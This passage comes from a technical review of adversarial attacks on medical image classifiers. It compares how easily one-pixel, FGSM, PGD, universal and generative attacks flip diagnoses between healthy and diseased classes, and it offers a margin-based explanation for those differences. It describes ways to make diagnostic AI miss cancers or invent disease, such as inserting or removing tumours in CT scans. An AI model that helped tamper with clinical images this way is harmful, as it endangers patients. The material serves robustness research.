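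The success rate on normal X-rays also fell slightly when the attack could change more pixels, from 18% with one pixel to 16% with three. As with the chest X-ray attacks of Ghamizi and colleagues, this suggests that the search missed some successful attacks, unless the attacked images differed between runs. This matters most where success rates are low, because a better search might succeed on many more of the COVID-19 images.

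When attacks on ResNet50 changed the class of a normal X-ray, the classifier gave the new diagnosis an average score of about 0.83. A score that high would give a doctor little warning that the diagnosis was wrong.

### When "normal" only means that nothing was found

The same study also includes a chest X-ray collection in which one image can show several of 14 findings. Tsai and colleagues attacked 100 images from each of five groups: normal, infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), effusion (fluid around the lung) and nodule (a small round spot). They counted 156 conversions from disease to normal and 95 from normal to disease, and concluded that converting disease to normal is easier.

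The attack made the classifier label 156 of 400 diseased X-rays as normal (39%) and 95 of 100 normal X-rays as something else (95%). The higher count for diseased X-rays doesn't show that they were easier to change, because the researchers attacked four times as many of them.

But the 39% and the 95% measure different things, because the attack was untargeted and any change in the list of findings counted as a success. For a normal X-ray, any such change moves it from healthy to diseased. For an X-ray with an effusion, the attack also succeeded if the classifier still reported the effusion but added a mass, and the search then did not need to continue towards normal. The attack changed the classifier's answer for 357 of the 400 diseased images, but 201 of those ended with a different set of findings instead of normal. A targeted attack might have changed many of those 201 to normal.

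Comparing one finding at a time gives yet another picture:

| Finding | Normal X-rays that acquired this finding alone | X-rays with this finding that became normal |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 51 of 100 | 54 of 100 |
| Atelectasis | 13 of 100 | 44 of 100 |
| Effusion | 8 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Nodule | 2 of 100 | 28 of 100 |

By this count, infiltration is about as easy to add to a normal X-ray as to remove, and the other three findings are easier to remove than to add. These are not directed success rates either, because more than half of the attacks on normal X-rays ended at infiltration, the dominant class here, and the search never tried to reach a nodule once it had found something else. Still, the table shows why "normal to disease, 95%" is a poor summary. Attacks could add some finding to nearly every normal X-ray, but they added a nodule and nothing else to only two.

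Much of the difficulty comes from the meaning of "normal", which the classifier reports only when none of its 14 disease scores passes 50%. Tsai and colleagues left all normal X-rays out of its training, partly because the network could otherwise have reached 94% accuracy by reporting no disease in any image. The classifier therefore learned to tell diseases apart without seeing a healthy chest. To make a normal X-ray look diseased, the attack needs to raise any one of the 14 scores above 50%. To make an X-ray with one finding look normal, it needs to lower that finding's score below 50% while keeping the other 13 below it too. The researchers note that the search often lowers the original score first, which alone is enough to produce "normal" and end the attack.

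The labels are uncertain too. A chest physician interviewed by Tsai and colleagues judged one X-ray labelled as infiltration to be normal. An attack that changes the classifier's answer for such a mislabelled image to "normal" makes the answer correct, but the study would count the attack as a success. The number of mislabelled images is unknown, so these 500 attacks can't be pooled with those on the single-answer classifiers.

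### Adding and removing diseased tissue

Zhou and colleagues found the reverse order in 2021. Their mammogram images came from 1,284 women, of whom 366 had cancer confirmed by biopsy. The other 918 were negative, a group that includes women with benign findings. The classifier was based on VGG11, an older and simpler convolutional network, and answered "cancer" when the score passed 0.5. Before the attack it recognised 44 of 74 cancer images and 319 of 364 negative ones. The researchers calculated success only on these correctly classified images, and they ran the experiment at two image sizes:

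| Image size in pixels | Cancer to negative | Negative to cancer | Gap towards negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1728 × 1408 | 42 of 44 (95.5%) | 209 of 319 (65.5%) | 30 points |
| 1024 × 832 | 38 of 43 (88.4%) | 202 of 303 (66.7%) | 22 points |

For the larger images, the 95% range for the gap is about 22 to 38 points. The true uncertainty is somewhat greater because several images can come from the same woman, but the direction of the gap is fairly certain. The overall success rate of 69.1% in the paper's abstract hides the gap almost completely. Of the 363 images in that average, 319 are negative, so the average is close to the rate for negative images.

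This experiment does not test resistance to small perturbations, because each of the two generative networks redraws the whole mammogram and no fixed budget limits the change. In training, one term penalizes departures from the original image, while another rewards producing an image of the opposite class. The balance between these terms can differ between the networks, so the changes to the cancer images and the negative images may differ considerably in size. A direction gap in the strict sense rules out such a difference.

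The edited images also carried strong signs of their new class. Zhou and colleagues measured how well the classifier separated cancer from negative images by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.82 for the real images at the larger size and 0.94 for the edited images, each labelled as the class it now imitated. The classifier may have separated the edited images better because the network that judged them during training began as a copy of the classifier, so the editing networks could learn which patterns that classifier responds to. The attack therefore mixes medical editing with something closer to an ordinary adversarial attack, and the published rates don't separate the two.

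The study has some indirect evidence against a large difference in quality between the two networks' edits, which could otherwise explain the gap. Five breast radiologists looked at a mixture of real and edited mammograms at the larger size and tried to spot the fakes. On average they identified 46% of the images with inserted cancer and 43% of those with cancer removed, so the two kinds of edit were about equally convincing to them. This doesn't show that the edits were equally convincing to the classifier.

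On lung scans, a classifier showed no difference between the two directions. In the 2019 attack *CT-GAN*, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues cut a small cube out of a three-dimensional CT scan and used a generative network to fill in its centre. One network learned to add large nodules of at least 10 mm, which suggest cancer. The other learned from harmless nodules under 3 mm. A lung-cancer screening model misdiagnosed 100% of the patients whose scans were altered, whether the attack had added or removed a tumour, so the test could not show whether one direction was easier.

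Whether inserted or removed nodules deceived radiologists more often depended on whether the radiologists knew about the attack. Before Mirsky and colleagues told them about it, they misread insertions slightly more often than removals (99% against 94%). Afterward, insertions deceived them in 60% of cases and removals in 87%. A suspicious reader can examine a nodule for signs of forgery, but a removed nodule leaves much less to examine. The removal network was also trained on about five times as many samples as the insertion network (58,089 against 11,323), so differences in the quality of the edits may have contributed.

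### Measurements from 2026

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (May 2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison on single-answer classifiers. It reports accuracy on three classes of chest X-ray before and after an attack with a perturbation budget of 0.021. Accuracy fell from 78% to 42% on normal X-rays, from 100% to 72% on COVID-19 and from 90% to 70% on other pneumonia. As a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, those are losses of 46%, 28% and 22%, so normal was again the easiest class to push images out of.

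After the attack, the classifier labelled 24 normal X-rays and 13 COVID-19 X-rays as other pneumonia. The published counts and percentages fit 50 images per class, which means that it misclassified 14 COVID-19 images in total and labelled at most one of them normal. It therefore mostly mistook COVID-19 for another disease when it got those images wrong, which a drop in accuracy alone would not show.

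For normal and other pneumonia, the figures allow only a rough estimate of the gap. Before the attack, the classifier correctly classified 39 normal and 45 pneumonia images. If the images it had already misclassified stayed wrong, the attack moved at least 13 of the 39 normal X-rays (33%) into pneumonia and at most 10 of the 45 pneumonia X-rays (22%) into normal. The 2023 results differ in the same direction, but with so few images here, a difference of 11 points could easily be due to chance.

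Other recent studies attack both healthy and diseased images but publish only a combined result. Curl and colleagues observe that most medical work judges robustness mainly by overall success rate. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, for instance, tests classifiers that separate healthy from diseased scans, including a vision transformer, a newer design than the convolutional networks above. FGSM changed 71% of predictions overall, and PGD and a similar method changed 93% to 100%. The study's chest X-ray test set has 234 normal and 390 pneumonia images. If a classifier labeled them all correctly, an attack that changed 71% of its predictions could have changed those for every normal image and 54% of the pneumonia images, or for every pneumonia image and only 23% of the normal ones.

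A single AUC also can't show whether an attack lowered the scores of diseased images, raised the scores of healthy ones, or both. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to redraw a chest X-ray, adjusting the generator's text instruction until the classifier's answer changed. For atelectasis, the AUC of a DenseNet classifier fell from 0.79 to 0.39. A value below 0.5 means that healthy X-rays now tend to score higher than diseased ones.

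Their printed examples go in both directions. FGSM changed the classifier's answer to "no finding" for two diseased X-rays but failed to change it for three healthy ones, while PGD and the generator changed it for all five. The FGSM results appear to contradict those of Tsai and colleagues, but five images chosen as illustrations can't establish a rate. The more useful result is that a clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images the generator redrew in the atelectasis test and for 73.8% in the test with many diseases. So a generator can mislead a classifier without changing a doctor's reading, which places this attack somewhere between adding faint noise and painting in a tumour.

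Some experiments cover only one direction by design. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports that FGSM reduced a classifier's accuracy on images of breast tissue slides from 98.90% to 10.99%. The test set has 65 benign and 91 malignant images, and these percentages correspond exactly to 90 and 10 out of 91, so they must describe the malignant images alone. If the one malignant image that the classifier had already misclassified stayed wrong, the attack made it label 80 of the other 90 (89%) as benign. Without results for the benign images, the gap between the two directions can't be calculated, but the result rules out the idea that diseased images resist small perturbations in general.

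*Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) describes an attack designed to favour one direction. Hyperspectral images record many wavelengths at each point, and the classifier assigns a tissue type to every pixel. As intended, the attack mostly made the classifier label tumour pixels as normal tissue, and it left most other pixels correctly classified. A large difference between the two directions here is evidence of the attack's design and doesn't show that the classifier's tumour predictions are easier to change.

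*Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026) describes replacing marked lesions in mammograms with healthy-looking tissue and adding the edited images to the training data for four classifiers. Editing only the marked area gives much tighter control than redrawing the whole image. The method only removes lesions, so the paper provides no comparison with inserting them.

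### Agreement and conflict

The results agree most for classifiers that assign one label per image and are tested with small perturbations. On chest X-rays and retinal scans, attacks changed healthy images to a disease label more easily than they changed diseased images to a healthy one, and the 2026 chest X-ray figures suggest the same pattern. Most of this evidence comes from one research group and one random search method. The gap ranges from 64 points in one pneumonia dataset to perhaps zero for pneumonia in another.

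The mammogram results show the opposite pattern, but they differ from the pixel attacks in the organ, the classifier, the size of the change and whether the medical content survives. Pal and colleagues come closest to separating these factors, since they ran gradient attacks and an image generator against the same classifiers. Publishing their success rates separately for healthy and diseased X-rays would show whether the kind of attack can change which direction succeeds more often. The tissue slides are harder to fit into any general rule, because an ordinary small perturbation caused most cancers to be classified as benign tumours.

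## Attacks among several diseases

Attacks can also make a classifier mistake one disease for another, and again one direction may be much easier than the other. The clearest recent case is the brain-scan classifier that Pagonis and colleagues described in November 2026. Gliomas need urgent treatment, while doctors commonly manage meningiomas less aggressively, so confusing the two can harm a patient either way.

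### Glioma and meningioma

The classifier was a 3D ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers that takes in a whole head scan instead of single slices. Pagonis and colleagues trained it on 1,801 patients, with four types of MRI scan for each, and kept back 250 glioma and 200 meningioma patients for testing. It diagnosed 96% of the test patients correctly. They then ran FGSM at three budgets and, as a control, added random changes of the same size:

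| Budget, in standard deviations | Glioma to meningioma | Meningioma to glioma | Gap in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 3 (−2 to 7) |
| 0.03 | 33.9% | 83.4% | 50 (41 to 58) |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 98.5% | 45 (38 to 51) |
| Random change, all budgets | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These rates cover only the 420 test patients whom the classifier diagnosed correctly with a score above 0.9. The percentages are consistent with 227 gliomas and 193 meningiomas. The selection left out just 11 correct diagnoses, seven gliomas and four meningiomas. Even if the attack at 0.03 had flipped all seven gliomas and none of the four meningiomas, the gap would still be 46 points.

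Before the attack, the classifier made more errors in the opposite direction. It mistook 16 of the 250 gliomas for meningiomas and only 3 of the 200 meningiomas for gliomas, so using these errors to predict the more vulnerable direction would have given the wrong answer.

Pagonis and colleagues do not directly explain why meningioma predictions flip more easily, but they discuss a related difference in their maps of which parts of a scan drive each diagnosis. Most layers of the network gave a usable map for gliomas, but for meningiomas, which grow outside the brain tissue, only a map that combined the deepest layer with earlier ones was reliable. In their example, that map highlighted the border between brain and skull around the tumour. They suggest that a glioma gives a compact local signal, whereas recognising a meningioma takes wider information about its position. Clinicians they consulted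 confirmed that doctors use both kinds of cue. This difference may be related to the flip rates, but no experiment in the study connects the two.

The scans of the two tumours also come from separate collections, with no record of the hospital, and even healthy tissue differs in brightness between the collections. Differences between scanners could therefore explain part of the gap.

### What a single step can establish

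The study used only FGSM, and an attack with more steps might have flipped scans that FGSM did not. The measured rates are therefore minimums. At a budget of 0.03, at least 83.4% of the meningiomas were vulnerable, so the true rate is between 83.4% and 100%. The glioma rate is less trustworthy because the true rate could be anything from 33.9% to 100%.

The result at the smallest budget, 0.01, adds to the doubt. A single step is most reliable at that budget, and attack success there hardly differed between the two tumours. The large gap appeared only at higher budgets. This pattern would appear if single steps were less reliable for gliomas than for meningiomas. It would also appear without that flaw, because attacks with a budget of 0.01 succeed on few scans of either tumour, which leaves little room for a gap.

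*LatAtk* (2025), which presents a newer attack on medical images, attributes FGSM's relatively low success rate to imprecise perturbations. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared a weak attack with a stronger one on two classifiers. One step with a budget of 2/255 cut accuracy from 87.5% to 10.8% for a melanoma classifier and from 89% to 19% for a classifier of diabetic eye disease. Four steps with a budget of 4/255 cut both to zero. Because the budget doubled as well, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps, but it does show that a slightly stronger attack caused errors on the images still classified correctly after one step.

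A cleaner comparison comes from outside medicine. *Detection of AI generated images using combined uncertainty measures* (2025) tests a classifier that separates natural images from AI-generated ones. At a budget of 0.01, its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 44.7% under FGSM and to 35.5% under PGD with ten steps. The published scores fit two classes of equal size, and they imply these rates for each direction:

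| Attack | AI-generated to natural | Natural to AI-generated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | about 93% | about 17% | 76 points |
| PGD, ten steps | about 99% | about 30% | 69 points |

The extra steps narrowed the gap here, but it remained large. If brain scans behave the same way, a stronger attack would flip more gliomas, but meningiomas would still be easier to flip. One example from a different field is weak evidence for that, though. Running PGD on the same 420 patients' scans would give much better evidence.

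Such a run would need a budget that leaves some predictions unchanged, because the repeated attacks in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* changed nearly all of them and left little room for a gap. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (Deem, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used budgets that leave more room, on classifiers for glioma, meningioma and pituitary tumours. With FGSM at 3% of the brightness range, one network lost about 22% of its accuracy on full-sized images, and another still diagnosed about 63% of smaller images correctly. These figures combine all three tumours. A breakdown by tumour would show whether meningioma is also the easiest diagnosis to change in classifiers of a different design.

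### Seven kinds of skin lesion

With more than two diseases, an attacked image can land in several wrong classes. Tsai and colleagues published a full table of this kind in 2023 for their one-pixel attack, with 100 untargeted attempts on each of seven skin lesions. Besides the lesions already introduced, these include benign keratosis (a harmless, scaly growth), actinic keratosis (a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer) and vascular lesions (growths of small blood vessels). The cells give the number of attempts that ended in each class:

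| Source class | Benign keratosis | Nevus | Dermato-fibroma | Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Left the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign keratosis | – | 18 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 41% |
| Nevus | 3 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 3 | 80% |
| Melanoma | 4 | 11 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Vascular lesion | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
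| Basal cell carcinoma | 7 | 12 | 4 | 3 | – | 6 | 32% |
| Actinic keratosis | 10 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 24 | – | 41% |

The attack changed dermatofibroma in 80% of attempts and nevus in 4%, the largest difference in the table. Dermatofibroma became basal cell carcinoma 57 times, and the reverse happened 4 times. No attempt ended in the vascular class.

The dermatofibroma row is based on very few images. The whole collection has 115, of which a fifth, about 23, were set aside for testing. The classifier recognised only 35% of these, or about eight. It also missed 44% of the melanomas, yet the attack's success rate for melanoma is only 16%, so Tsai and colleagues evidently did not count lesions that were misclassified from the start as successes. If they attacked only correctly classified test images, the 100 attempts on dermatofibroma used about eight different images.

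The study's conclusion that normal skin images are easier to turn into diseased ones than the reverse depends on dermatofibroma. Tsai and colleagues counted nevus, benign keratosis and dermatofibroma as normal, and the other four classes as diseases. They found 83 changes from normal to disease (28% of attempts) and 61 from disease to normal (15%), but 60 of the 83 started from dermatofibroma. Without that class, 23 of 200 attempts turned normal into disease (11.5%) and 53 of 400 turned disease into normal (13%), so normal images were no longer easier to change. The nevus, by far the most common harmless lesion, was the hardest class to change, which is the opposite of the result for normal chest X-rays and retinal scans under the same attack.

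### Where images land and how hard each pair is

Because the attack was untargeted, the table shows which classes the images ended up in, not how hard it is to move an image into a particular class. The search stopped at the first wrong class it reached, so the zero for dermatofibroma to melanoma doesn't mean that this change is impossible.

The counts do set limits on the directed success rate, provided that a targeted search would be as thorough as the untargeted one. The share of A's images that landed in B is the lowest possible rate from A to B, and the share that left A at all is the highest. These are the limits for some of the pairs:

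| Class A | Class B | A to B | B to A | Possible gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatofibroma | Basal cell carcinoma | 57–80% | 4–32% | 25 to 76 |
| Benign keratosis | Nevus | 18–41% | 3–4% | 14 to 38 |
| Melanoma | Nevus | 11–16% | 0–4% | 7 to 16 |
| Actinic keratosis | Basal cell carcinoma | 24–41% | 6–32% | −8 to 35 |
| Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | 1–16% | 3–32% | −31 to 13 |

Turning a dermatofibroma into a basal cell carcinoma is easier than the reverse by at least 25 points, but with so few images, even a gap this large is uncertain. The gap between benign keratosis and nevus is better supported. Melanoma to nevus, which may leave a dangerous cancer untreated, also looks easier than nevus to melanoma, but with 100 attempts per class, a gap of 7 points could be due to chance. For the last two pairs, the data in the table are not enough to tell which direction is easier.

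It is also uncertain which class is dominant. Tsai and colleagues rank nevus highest, with a score of 37.5%, then basal cell carcinoma at 27.6% and benign keratosis at 21.3%. They computed these scores by averaging each row's shares of successful attacks, so the four successes on nevi count as much as the 80 on dermatofibromas. Three nevi misclassified as benign keratosis account for half of that class's score. As a share of attempts, 15.5% of the other classes' images were misclassified as basal cell carcinoma and 11.3% as nevus. Leaving out the dermatofibromas reverses the order, with 10% for nevus and 7% for basal cell carcinoma.

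### Dominant classes under universal perturbations

In 2021, Hirano and colleagues built universal perturbations for seven types of network. The untargeted patterns drove most skin and retinal images into one or two dominant classes, and those classes depended on the network:

| Images | Network | Dominant class |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Inception V3 | Actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma |
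| Skin lesions | VGG16 | Benign keratosis |
| Retinal scans | Inception V3 | CNV |
| Retinal scans | ResNet50 | DME |
| Chest X-rays | VGG16 | Pneumonia |
| Chest X-rays | VGG19 | Normal |

The researchers limited the total length of these patterns. When they instead limited the largest change to any single pixel, VGG16 labelled most chest X-rays normal, so changing the measure of size reversed the dominant class for the same network and images. Inception V3 had no dominant class for chest X-rays, and the pattern swapped the two answers for most images.

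Hirano and colleagues suspect that class size is responsible in the skin images. Their algorithm tries to change as many predictions as possible, and 67% of the training images are nevi. A pattern that makes the classifier always answer "nevus" could therefore fool it on only about a third of the images, while one that makes it always answer "dermatofibroma" would fool it on 99%. This explains well why nevus was not dominant, but it explains less well which class was, because always answering "benign keratosis" would still fool the classifier on 89%. Class size also can't explain the retinal results, since that training set had 1,960 scans of each class.

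The patterns were mostly specific to one network. Those built for Inception V3 changed an average of only about 2% of other networks' predictions for retinal scans and 10% for chest X-rays, but 45% for skin lesions. This fits the idea that which class dominates depends more on the particular trained network than on the disease.

Chest X-rays with several possible findings are an exception. Their dominant class, infiltration, is also the most common single finding in the public image collection, whereas the dominant class in the skin images was rare. When Tsai and colleagues attacked normal X-rays by changing one pixel, infiltration was the most common result. Xu and colleagues had earlier used PGD on a different network with images from the same collection, and their count of infiltration labels rose from 38,000 to 210,000. They counted how often two labels occurred together, so one image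 could count several times.

### Targeted patterns and the baseline

Hirano and colleagues also aimed patterns at two chosen classes in each collection. They report the share of all test images that ended in the target class, including those already there. For Inception V3 this share was 93% for nevus and 94% for melanoma, which looks like a tie. But the classifier assigned 66% of the images to nevus and 12% to melanoma under a random pattern of the same size. The baseline correction turns the two rates into 81% and 94%. The same correction for all seven networks gives the following percentages:

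| Network | Into nevus | Into melanoma | Into normal retina | Into CNV | Into normal chest | Into pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 81 | 94 | 79 | 95 | 92 | 87 |
| VGG16 | 63 | 35 | 9 | 97 | 91 | 90 |
| VGG19 | 70 | 61 | 21 | 97 | 95 | 91 |
| ResNet50 | 94 | 91 | 80 | 98 | 91 | 91 |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 81 | 97 | 79 | 95 | 96 | 89 |
| DenseNet121 | 77 | 89 | 22 | 84 | 89 | 85 |
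| DenseNet169 | 79 | 92 | 22 | 90 | 91 | 87 |

In the skin results, the easier target class varied by network. Four networks were easier to push towards melanoma, the two VGG networks were easier to push towards nevus, and ResNet50 showed little difference. These comparisons use the rate at which images from all other classes were pushed into the target class, so they don't directly show how attacks from nevus to melanoma compare with attacks from melanoma to nevus. For Inception V3, at least 92% of nevi must have been classified as melanoma after the attack, but the share of melanomas classified as nevi could be anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

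For retinal scans, all seven networks were easier to push towards CNV than towards normal. The difference is greatest for VGG16, where the uncorrected rates are 98% and 32%. The three source classes for each target have equal numbers of test scans, so the table also puts limits on the rates between CNV and normal alone. The pattern aimed at CNV failed on 3% of the other scans, so it moved at least 91% of the normal scans, even if every failure was a normal one. The pattern aimed at normal moved 9% of the other scans, so it moved at most 28% of the CNV scans, even if every success was a CNV one. The gap is therefore more than 60 points, and unequal training classes can't be the cause. It also agrees with the one-pixel results, in which healthy retinal scans were much easier to change than diseased ones.

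However, that gap depends on the budget. The budget for these retinal patterns was 6% of an average image's total length. At a budget of 8%, a follow-up study by Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, gives uncorrected success rates for VGG16 of 98.6% into normal and 99.9% into CNV. The follow-up also measured size differently, by the largest change to any single pixel, so the larger budget may not be the only reason the gap closed.

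Chest X-rays have only two classes, so the table gives the directed rates themselves. They are nearly symmetric, with gaps of 0 to 8 points, mostly towards normal. Tsai and colleagues also attacked a ResNet50, using X-rays from the same collection, and found a gap of 64 points towards pneumonia. Their network was trained on nearly three times as many pneumonia X-rays as normal ones, while Hirano and colleagues used 900 of each. The attacks also differed, and the table's rates, at around 90%, leave little room for a gap. Still, the gap can't be a fixed property of healthy and infected lungs, because it was 64 points on one ResNet50 and zero on the other.

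### The COVID-19 networks

In another early study, *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an open-source network that sorts chest X-rays into normal, COVID-19 and other pneumonia. They reported "no remarkable difference" in the success of targeted attacks between the three target classes, apart from somewhat higher rates for COVID-19 in the larger network.

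That description holds only for the uncorrected totals. With a budget of 1% per pixel, the patterns against the smaller network brought the share of test images classified as the target class to 65% for normal, 62% for pneumonia and 84% for COVID-19. With a random pattern, the shares were 46%, 42% and 13%. The corrected rates are 35%, 35% and 82%.

The gap is even clearer in the results by source class. Patterns aimed at COVID-19 made the classifier label about 80% of the normal and pneumonia X-rays as COVID-19, but patterns aimed at normal or pneumonia worked on almost none of the COVID-19 images. Attacks from normal to pneumonia, and the reverse, each succeeded on about half of the images. The test set had only 31 COVID-19 images, too few to alter a difference of this size. At a budget of 2%, the gap disappeared because nearly every attack succeeded in every direction.

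Hirano and colleagues offer two explanations for why the attacks tend to produce COVID-19 predictions. Only 152 of the 13,569 training images showed COVID-19, so an untargeted pattern causes the most errors by making the network label every image COVID-19. Training also gave extra weight to errors on COVID-19, which may have made this decision more sensitive to small pixel changes.

Neither explanation fits every case. COVID-19 was the largest class in Tsai and colleagues' training data, with 16,490 of 30,130 images, yet their one-pixel attack changed predictions from normal to COVID-19 more easily than the reverse. Pagonis and colleagues also gave extra weight to their smaller class, meningioma, but the attack mostly moved images out of that class. The extra weight was slight because their classes were much closer in size, with 1,001 gliomas and 800 meningiomas.

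### Patterns made from ordinary photographs

An attacker without medical images can build a universal perturbation from everyday photographs. Minagi and colleagues did this with 100,000 photographs from each of two public collections, and attacked three of the networks from the 2021 study. Most targeted patterns worked almost as well as those made from medical images. The exceptions, again in uncorrected rates, affected particular classes on particular networks:

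| Target class | Network | Medical images | Photographs | Random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | VGG16 | 98% | 10–11% | 9% |
| CNV | ResNet50 | 99.7% | 36–48% | 26% |
| Pneumonia | All three | 98–99.8% | 60–80% | 44–46% |

The patterns aimed at melanoma barely beat random noise on VGG16, yet they reached 94% to 97% on the other two networks. On ResNet50 with retinal scans, patterns made from medical scans reached over 99% for both normal and CNV, while patterns made from photographs reached over 99% for normal but no more than 48% for CNV. The classifier, test scans and budget were the same, so the choice of source images was enough to create a large difference between target classes.

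Minagi and colleagues attribute such differences to how the medical networks classify photographs. The chest X-ray networks labelled about 80% of the photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm changes its pattern only for images not yet classified as the target, so it skips most of the photographs when building a pneumonia pattern, which fits the weak pneumonia results. The researchers extend the explanation to patterns that target the normal class in retinal scans, but those succeeded at least 92% of the time, and the weak CNV patterns remain unexplained. The researchers also suggest choosing or altering the photographs so that the network's predictions are spread more evenly across the classes. If the pneumonia patterns then became as strong as those made from X-rays, that would confirm that the choice of source images had caused the difference.

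## Distance to the decision boundary and the choice of threshold

The simplest explanation for an uneven attack is that images of one class lie closer to the decision boundary than images of the other. An obvious objection is that glioma is as close to meningioma as meningioma is to glioma, so attacks should succeed equally often in both directions. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) comes close to this symmetric view of distance. It treats a table of attacks between classes of everyday photographs as an "indirect distance map", and its tables were roughly symmetric.

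An attack only has to move an image to the decision boundary, not all the way to a typical image of the other class. The distance between two classes is the same in both directions, but the images of one class can lie closer to the boundary than those of the other, and they then need a smaller change to reach it.

Su and colleagues suggested that the shape of a class's region might explain the exceptions in their tables, such as ships, which were easy to turn into other classes but hard to produce from them. If the region for "ship" is long and thin, all its images lie near an edge, and images of other classes rarely land inside it. Images in a wide region can lie far from any edge. Su and colleagues did not measure the regions, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

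### The margin in a linear classifier

The argument is exact for a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b$. Let the classifier answer B when the score is positive and A when it is negative. If an attack may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the score can move by at most

$$|w\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

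FGSM reaches this limit, so the smallest per-pixel change that brings an image to the boundary is

$$m(x)=\frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_1}$$

Suppose an image has 50,176 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average magnitude of 0.001. Their magnitudes add up to about 50, so an image with a score of −0.5 reaches the boundary when each pixel changes by 0.01, or 2 to 3 levels on the usual 0–255 brightness scale.

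*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that, for a linear classifier, an adversarial example exists if an image lies closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true boundary between the classes. Images of a disease can therefore be easy to attack, even when the disease looks very different from the alternative, if training placed the boundary too close to them.

The limit $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ is the same for every image and in both directions, as long as no pixel is already at its darkest or brightest value. So in a linear classifier, a direction gap under FGSM comes entirely from how the two classes' scores are distributed around the threshold.

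### How the budget and the threshold change the gap

Suppose the scores of class A follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and those of class B have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. An attack moves every score towards the other class by a fixed shift. At a threshold of 0 and a shift of 1, it flips the images of A that score between −1 and 0. These are 13.6% of all A images, or 14% of the 97.7% that the classifier recognised. The same calculation gives the other rates:

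| Threshold | Shift | A recognised before attack | B recognised before attack | A to B | B to A | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 84% | 14% | 18% | −4 |
| 0 | 2 | 98% | 84% | 49% | 41% | 8 |
| −1 | 1 | 84% | 93% | 41% | 10% | 31 |

Which direction is easier to attack depends on the perturbation budget. B's scores are widely spread, so a weak attack flips the images very close to the threshold, but many others lie far away. A's scores are packed together about 2 units from the threshold, so a weak attack flips few images, and then many flip within a small increase in budget. The two success rates cross at a shift of about 1.5.

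Moving the threshold has a larger effect. If the score is the log-odds of B against A, lowering the threshold from 0 to −1 lowers the probability cut-off from 0.5 to 0.27. A hospital might do this to miss fewer cases of disease B. In this example, it would raise the share of B cases recognised from 84% to 93%, but the same attack on the same network and images would now turn 41% of the healthy images into false alarms.

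### Margins in a network and between several classes

A neural network has no fixed set of weights for its pixels, but its gradient at an image can stand in for them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this idea into an attack that estimates the margin. For an image of class A and a rival class $k$, the estimate for a per-pixel budget is

$$m_k(x)\approx\frac{|f_k(x)-f_A(x)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x)-\nabla f_A(x)\|_1}$$

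where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$. The top is the lead that the attack has to overcome, and the bottom shows how fast the lead shrinks as the pixels change. DeepFool computes this for every rival, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the answer changes.

With several classes, an image has a separate margin for each other class, and the class with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. Suppose that for a retinal scan with DME, the DME score is 2 points above the score for "normal" and 3 above the score for CNV. Dividing these differences by their denominators, 40 for normal and 100 for CNV, gives estimated margins of 0.05 and 0.03, so an untargeted attack would probably change the prediction to CNV. A targeted attack toward "normal" may need a perturbation larger than 0.05, because the score for normal must also overtake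 the score for CNV.

*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* suggests that an attacker who has trouble reaching a target class could go through a third class that lies between the original class and the target. This may help a search that would otherwise get stuck, but it can't reduce the smallest perturbation needed, because the budget applies to the total change from the original image.

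The straight-line estimate can be wrong because a network's slope can change along the line. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for finding every point along a line where a network changes from one linear piece to another. FGSM directions crossed more pieces than random directions did, which contradicts the assumption by Goodfellow and colleagues that an image and its attacked version share one linear region. The estimate can still be good if the pieces have similar slopes, but the possible change in slope explains why DeepFool recalculates the gradient after each step.

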